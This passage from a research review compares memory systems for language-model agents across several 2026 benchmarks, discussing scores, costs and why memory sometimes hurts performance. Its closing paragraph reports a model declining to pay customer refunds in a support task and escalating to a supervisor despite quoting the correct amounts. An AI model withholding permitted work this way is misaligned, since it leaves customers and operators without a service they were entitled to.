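The average gives 20 physics tasks as much weight as 270 trips, so the two-point gap between Letta and full context means little. In the individual columns, Letta did better than full context on web searches, whose histories averaged 122,000 tokens, and worse on mathematics, where the agent had to reuse exact intermediate results. Letta averaged 133 seconds per session, compared with 74 for full context.

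These results don't fully test MemGPT's approach because, by default, the program retrieved memories only once, at the start of each session. The acting agent couldn't search again when it found that it was missing information.

Much of the failure behind the near-zero scores could come from ordinary mistakes that accumulate, so the scores don't show that the agents forgot everything. With full context, GPT-5 mini made 58% of the individual purchases correctly. If each purchase had an independent 58% chance of being right, the agent would complete all six only about 4% of the time (0.58⁶ ≈ 0.04). In *Harness the Memory* (2026), a much weaker model, Qwen3 8B, had partial-credit scores between 2.6% and 4.0% on the travel tasks with every method.

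Memory can also preserve a bad guess. In one of He and colleagues' searches, the agent first had to find someone whose undergraduate degree came from a different university than their later ones, and it chose Barack Obama. Later sessions added conditions about a scientific paper and a geobiology award, but the agent kept trying to make Obama fit and gave him as its final answer with 95% confidence.

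### Tests by companies that sell memory

In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their company's product, MemoryLake, on MemoryArena, also with GPT-5 mini. MemoryLake averaged 20.5%, compared with 13.6% for full context, 13.5% for embedding search and 13.0% for Mem0. Its lead over the next-best system was three of 20 physics tasks, one of 40 mathematics tasks and one of 20 web searches. Those are too few tasks to establish that MemoryLake is better, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. They also disclose their commercial interest.

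The team's results for the other systems are more useful. Embedding search had no advantage over full context this time. The team couldn't reconstruct He and colleagues' web-search scores. Mem0 initially completed none of the 20 searches because its service rejected any single entry longer than 100,000 tokens. It completed three after the researchers shortened the entries, keeping about 30% of the text.

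DolphinBench, a test by Rathi and colleagues at Mem0, has 600 tasks for three invented professionals, each of whom has about 500,000 tokens of past messages. It includes only tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna completed twice when given the relevant messages and failed twice without them. This excludes tasks that an agent can solve without memory, which many other tests include. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. "Built-in" is the memory that comes with the agent software.

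| Model | Built-in | Mem0 | Honcho | Hindsight | Supermemory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.7 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 59.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.5 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3 | 32.3 | 35.8 | – | – |

Mem0 came first with two of the three models, but only by small margins. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 30 more tasks with Mem0 than with the built-in memory, while the total cost rose from $61 to $96, or about $1.16 per extra task. MiniMax M3 gained much more from Mem0. Supermemory did worse than the built-in memory with both models that used it.

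The table isn't a fair comparison of models, because it includes only tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve. It also has no full-context baseline, and none of the products is MemGPT, A-Mem or MemInsight.

### Finding details in an agent's own history

An agent's record of its own work has less filler than a conversation and is dense with commands, tables, file names and error messages. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected such records from web browsing, programming, database work, games and other tasks, and wrote 2,496 questions about them, such as which earlier action made a later one possible. The table gives the results with Qwen3 32B.

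| What the model worked from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AMA-Agent, Zhao and colleagues' own system | 57.2% |
| The whole history | 51.8% |
| Embedding search | 42.3% |
| MemGPT | 33.0% |
| A-Mem | 31.9% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% |

MemGPT and A-Mem each scored nearly 20 points below full context, in which the model reads the whole record. The average record is about 57,000 tokens long, so the test mainly covers histories that a current model can read whole. On artificial records, accuracy with full context fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, scored 72.3% when reading everything, which was better than any memory system using Qwen3.

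Zhao and colleagues used records from BabyAI, a simulated grid world, to find where A-Mem lost information. The model answered 46% of questions correctly when given the original steps containing the evidence, 29% when given A-Mem's version of those steps, and 24% when A-Mem also had to find them. Most of the loss therefore occurred when A-Mem wrote the steps to memory. This is surprising because A-Mem is supposed to keep the original text. Perhaps A-Mem's generated descriptions distracted the model, or the test didn't give it the whole note.

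#### Lost in writing or missed in reading

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems on five kinds of task: personal conversations, searches of a large text collection, questions about agents' histories, MemoryAgentBench's memory tests, and tasks that require action. The eight were SimpleMem, LightMem, PlugMem, HippoRAG, AMA-Agent, Mem-T, MemRL and full context. The study also tested DCI-Lite, an agent that searches unedited records by exact text and opens the ones it selects. It didn't include MemGPT, A-Mem or MemInsight.

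The researchers had another model check whether each store still contained the answers to 60 questions about agents' histories. The table shows the results alongside the average scores on the three groups of AMA-Bench questions that Chen and colleagues used.

| System | Answer still in the store | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 10% | 20.8% |
| SimpleMem | 35% | 13.4% |
| AMA-Agent | 83% | 21.3% |
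| PlugMem | 98% | 19.9% |
| DCI-Lite | – | 31.6% |
| Full context | – | 35.4% |

The check is only approximate, since HippoRAG answered more questions correctly than its store seems to allow. But the difference between PlugMem's two columns is too large for this imprecision to explain.

HippoRAG loses details when it stores text in memory because it converts the text into relations between named things, such as a person and an employer. Answering one question requires knowing which step returned from a product page and how many times the agent had scrolled before that. HippoRAG discards step numbers and actions, so no later search can recover them.

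PlugMem keeps the full record but often fails to find the answer in it. A program chooses one of PlugMem's three stores and returns a short note. If the note omits the step number, the model can't retrieve the original record.

AMA-Agent's score also contradicts the *AMA-Bench* paper, where it beat full context by five points with the same model. In the newer study, it scored 14 points below full context. Chen and colleagues report gaps in the released code, which they adapted to match the paper's description. They also marked answers more strictly and used only part of the test, so AMA-Agent's advantage may depend on details that the paper doesn't give.

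#### AutoMEM

DCI-Lite had the best average rank across task types, although it did badly on LoCoMo's conversations. Chen and colleagues built AutoMEM to combine DCI-Lite's flexible search with an index of summaries. For each question, the agent can search the original text, open a record, query the index, or, if the history is short, send all of it to the answering model. A model then judges whether the evidence is enough. If not, it describes what is missing and the agent tries again.

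On LoCoMo, AutoMEM scored 67.3%, compared with 45.0% for DCI-Lite, 61.5% for full context and 66.5% for Mem-T. The 49.6% improvement the paper claims is relative to DCI-Lite. AutoMEM's lead over Mem-T amounts to fewer than two questions out of 200, and LoCoMo's faults make small leads even less meaningful. AutoMEM also had the best average rank across all the tests, 3.10 against 4.10 for DCI-Lite, but its largest gain was on LoCoMo.

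AutoMEM used about 24,800 tokens per LoCoMo question, more than the 19,800 needed to read the conversation. A version limited to one round of searching used 6,900 tokens and scored 63.5%. That version is probably the better choice when token use matters.

Chen and colleagues present AutoMEM as an agent that manages its own memory, but its four tools only read memory. A fixed process writes the summaries and builds the index. The result supports letting an agent control its searches, as the earlier results with file-based memory did, but provides no evidence about letting it decide what to save.

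### From better answers to completed tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested whether how well an agent answers questions predicts how well it completes tasks. They ran the same Qwen3 32B agent with six memory methods in TextWorld, a text adventure, and Spider2, a set of database tasks. The correlation between correct answers and completed tasks was 0.96 in TextWorld and 0.98 in Spider2.

Questions about an agent's history can be used to identify very poor memory systems, but they are less useful for choosing between similar ones. In Spider2, question scores ranged from 12.9% to 57.4%, but task success ranged only from 15.6% to 26.2%. In TextWorld, four methods had question scores within about two points of each other, yet their success rates ranged from 27.5% to 37.5%. These results cover only six methods, which did not include MemGPT or A-Mem.

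Memory gave no consistent advantage when Chen and colleagues tested agents directly on tasks that require action. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, a Qwen2.5 7B agent completed 46.7% of 60 tasks with full context. The best memory systems completed 43.3%, two tasks fewer. Differences on shopping tasks were also mostly small enough to be due to chance. On a modified version of MemoryArena's travel test, every memory system beat full context, by up to six points, but full context scored higher in the other two comparisons of partial credit on travel. The modified test included only 30 trips, so its results are weak evidence for memory.

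The same ALFWorld agent improved greatly, to a 71.7% success rate, when it received a sheet of rules that the researchers distilled from expert examples. The memory systems had mostly recorded what happened in particular attempts rather than procedures the agent could reuse. Even with the rules, the agent still failed 17 tasks because the next step depended on the current situation, such as which cupboards were open. Training the agent on the tasks raised its success rate further, to 86.7%.

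Memory also matters less when an agent can recover its progress some other way. *MemGym* (2026) compared the same agent with and without memory. Memory made little difference to programming, where the files already record the work, but raised success on conversations and web tasks by roughly five to nine points. In two sets of artificial tests on code and research, A-Mem held up best under the heaviest load, where simple search failed. This is the strongest result for A-Mem on agent tasks, but it conflicts with A-Mem's poor results on AMA-Bench. MemGym and AMA-Bench differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

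### When memory makes an agent worse

An average can hide harm. If memory helps with ten tasks and causes ten others to fail, the score stays the same. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured the two effects separately:

gain = share of previously failed tasks that succeed with memory

regression = share of previously solved tasks that fail with memory

The agents first attempted a set of practice tasks. Each memory system turned the records of these attempts into lessons, which the agents then used on new tasks in household simulations, science experiments, crafting, customer service and everyday apps. This tests memory of how to do something rather than of facts about a user. Most of the experiments used DeepSeek V4 Flash.

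Without memory, the agent scored 79.5 on average. Three existing memory methods, AWM, ReasoningBank and ExpeL, raised the average to between 80.3 and 81.7, but on some tests they did worse than using no memory. With GLM-5.3 Flash, AWM lowered the average from 71.2 to 68.2.

Agents also fail by chance. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. The rate was similar or higher with the three existing memory methods. Memory therefore can't be responsible for every new failure, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 355 failures that occurred with memory on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without it.

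| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was valid but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| The agent followed one lesson when memory held a better one | 28 |
| No visible link to memory | 171 |

By this count, memory contributed to 52% of the failures. In one case, the agent followed a lesson that a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. It stopped there and failed, although the record from which the lesson was drawn contradicted the lesson. Errors like this are hard to avoid because the system gets feedback only on whether an attempt succeeded, not on which action determined the outcome.

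Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the full record of the attempt that produced it. The agent receives all the lessons and is told to open the record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed attempt. WikiTrace averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for an agent that had the same lessons without the records. It lowered regression from 6.5% to 4.5% but cost 17% more per task.

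Some of the improvement may come from the instruction to check lessons, which the other agent didn't receive. But access to the records clearly mattered in some cases. In the three text-based simulations, the agent changed its plan in 43% of the runs where it opened a record. Keeping the original records therefore helps an agent correct its lessons as well as recover missing facts. However, the method puts every lesson in the prompt, so it would need a search once there were too many.

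### Designs and models that remain untested

No published study appears to compare MemGPT, A-Mem and MemInsight together on long tasks. None of the tests in this table includes MemInsight, and only Zhao and colleagues include both MemGPT and A-Mem.

| Study | What it tests | Main models | Designs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Mishra | Linked sessions | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | None |
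| He and colleagues | Linked sessions | GPT-5 mini | MemGPT, as Letta |
| Zhan and colleagues | Linked sessions | GPT-5 mini | None |
| Rathi and colleagues | Tasks after a long history | GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax M3, Claude Sonnet 5 | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mostly questions about one long task | Qwen3 32B | MemGPT, A-Mem |
| Chen and colleagues | Questions and actions | Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 7B | None |
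| Lee and colleagues | Lessons from earlier tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash | None |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. A better model still can't supply a private fact that is missing from its context window, so linked sessions will still need some form of memory. In small additional tests by Mishra and Mishra, neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor Claude Sonnet 5 completed any of the dependent tasks without memory.

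The best kind of memory may still be different for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75% of the customer-support tasks that involved updated facts when it used embedding search, and 100% with the summary, the fact store or full replay. The older models showed the same pattern, but the Sonnet 5 result comes from only one domain and about 20 dependent tasks.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. With full replay, it completed only 75% of the same tasks, although it quoted the correct refund amounts. It declined to pay some refunds and asked for a supervisor's approval because the record contained only the customer's claims and its own messages repeating them. A memory that recorded who had authorised each refund would have given the model the information it needed to decide.
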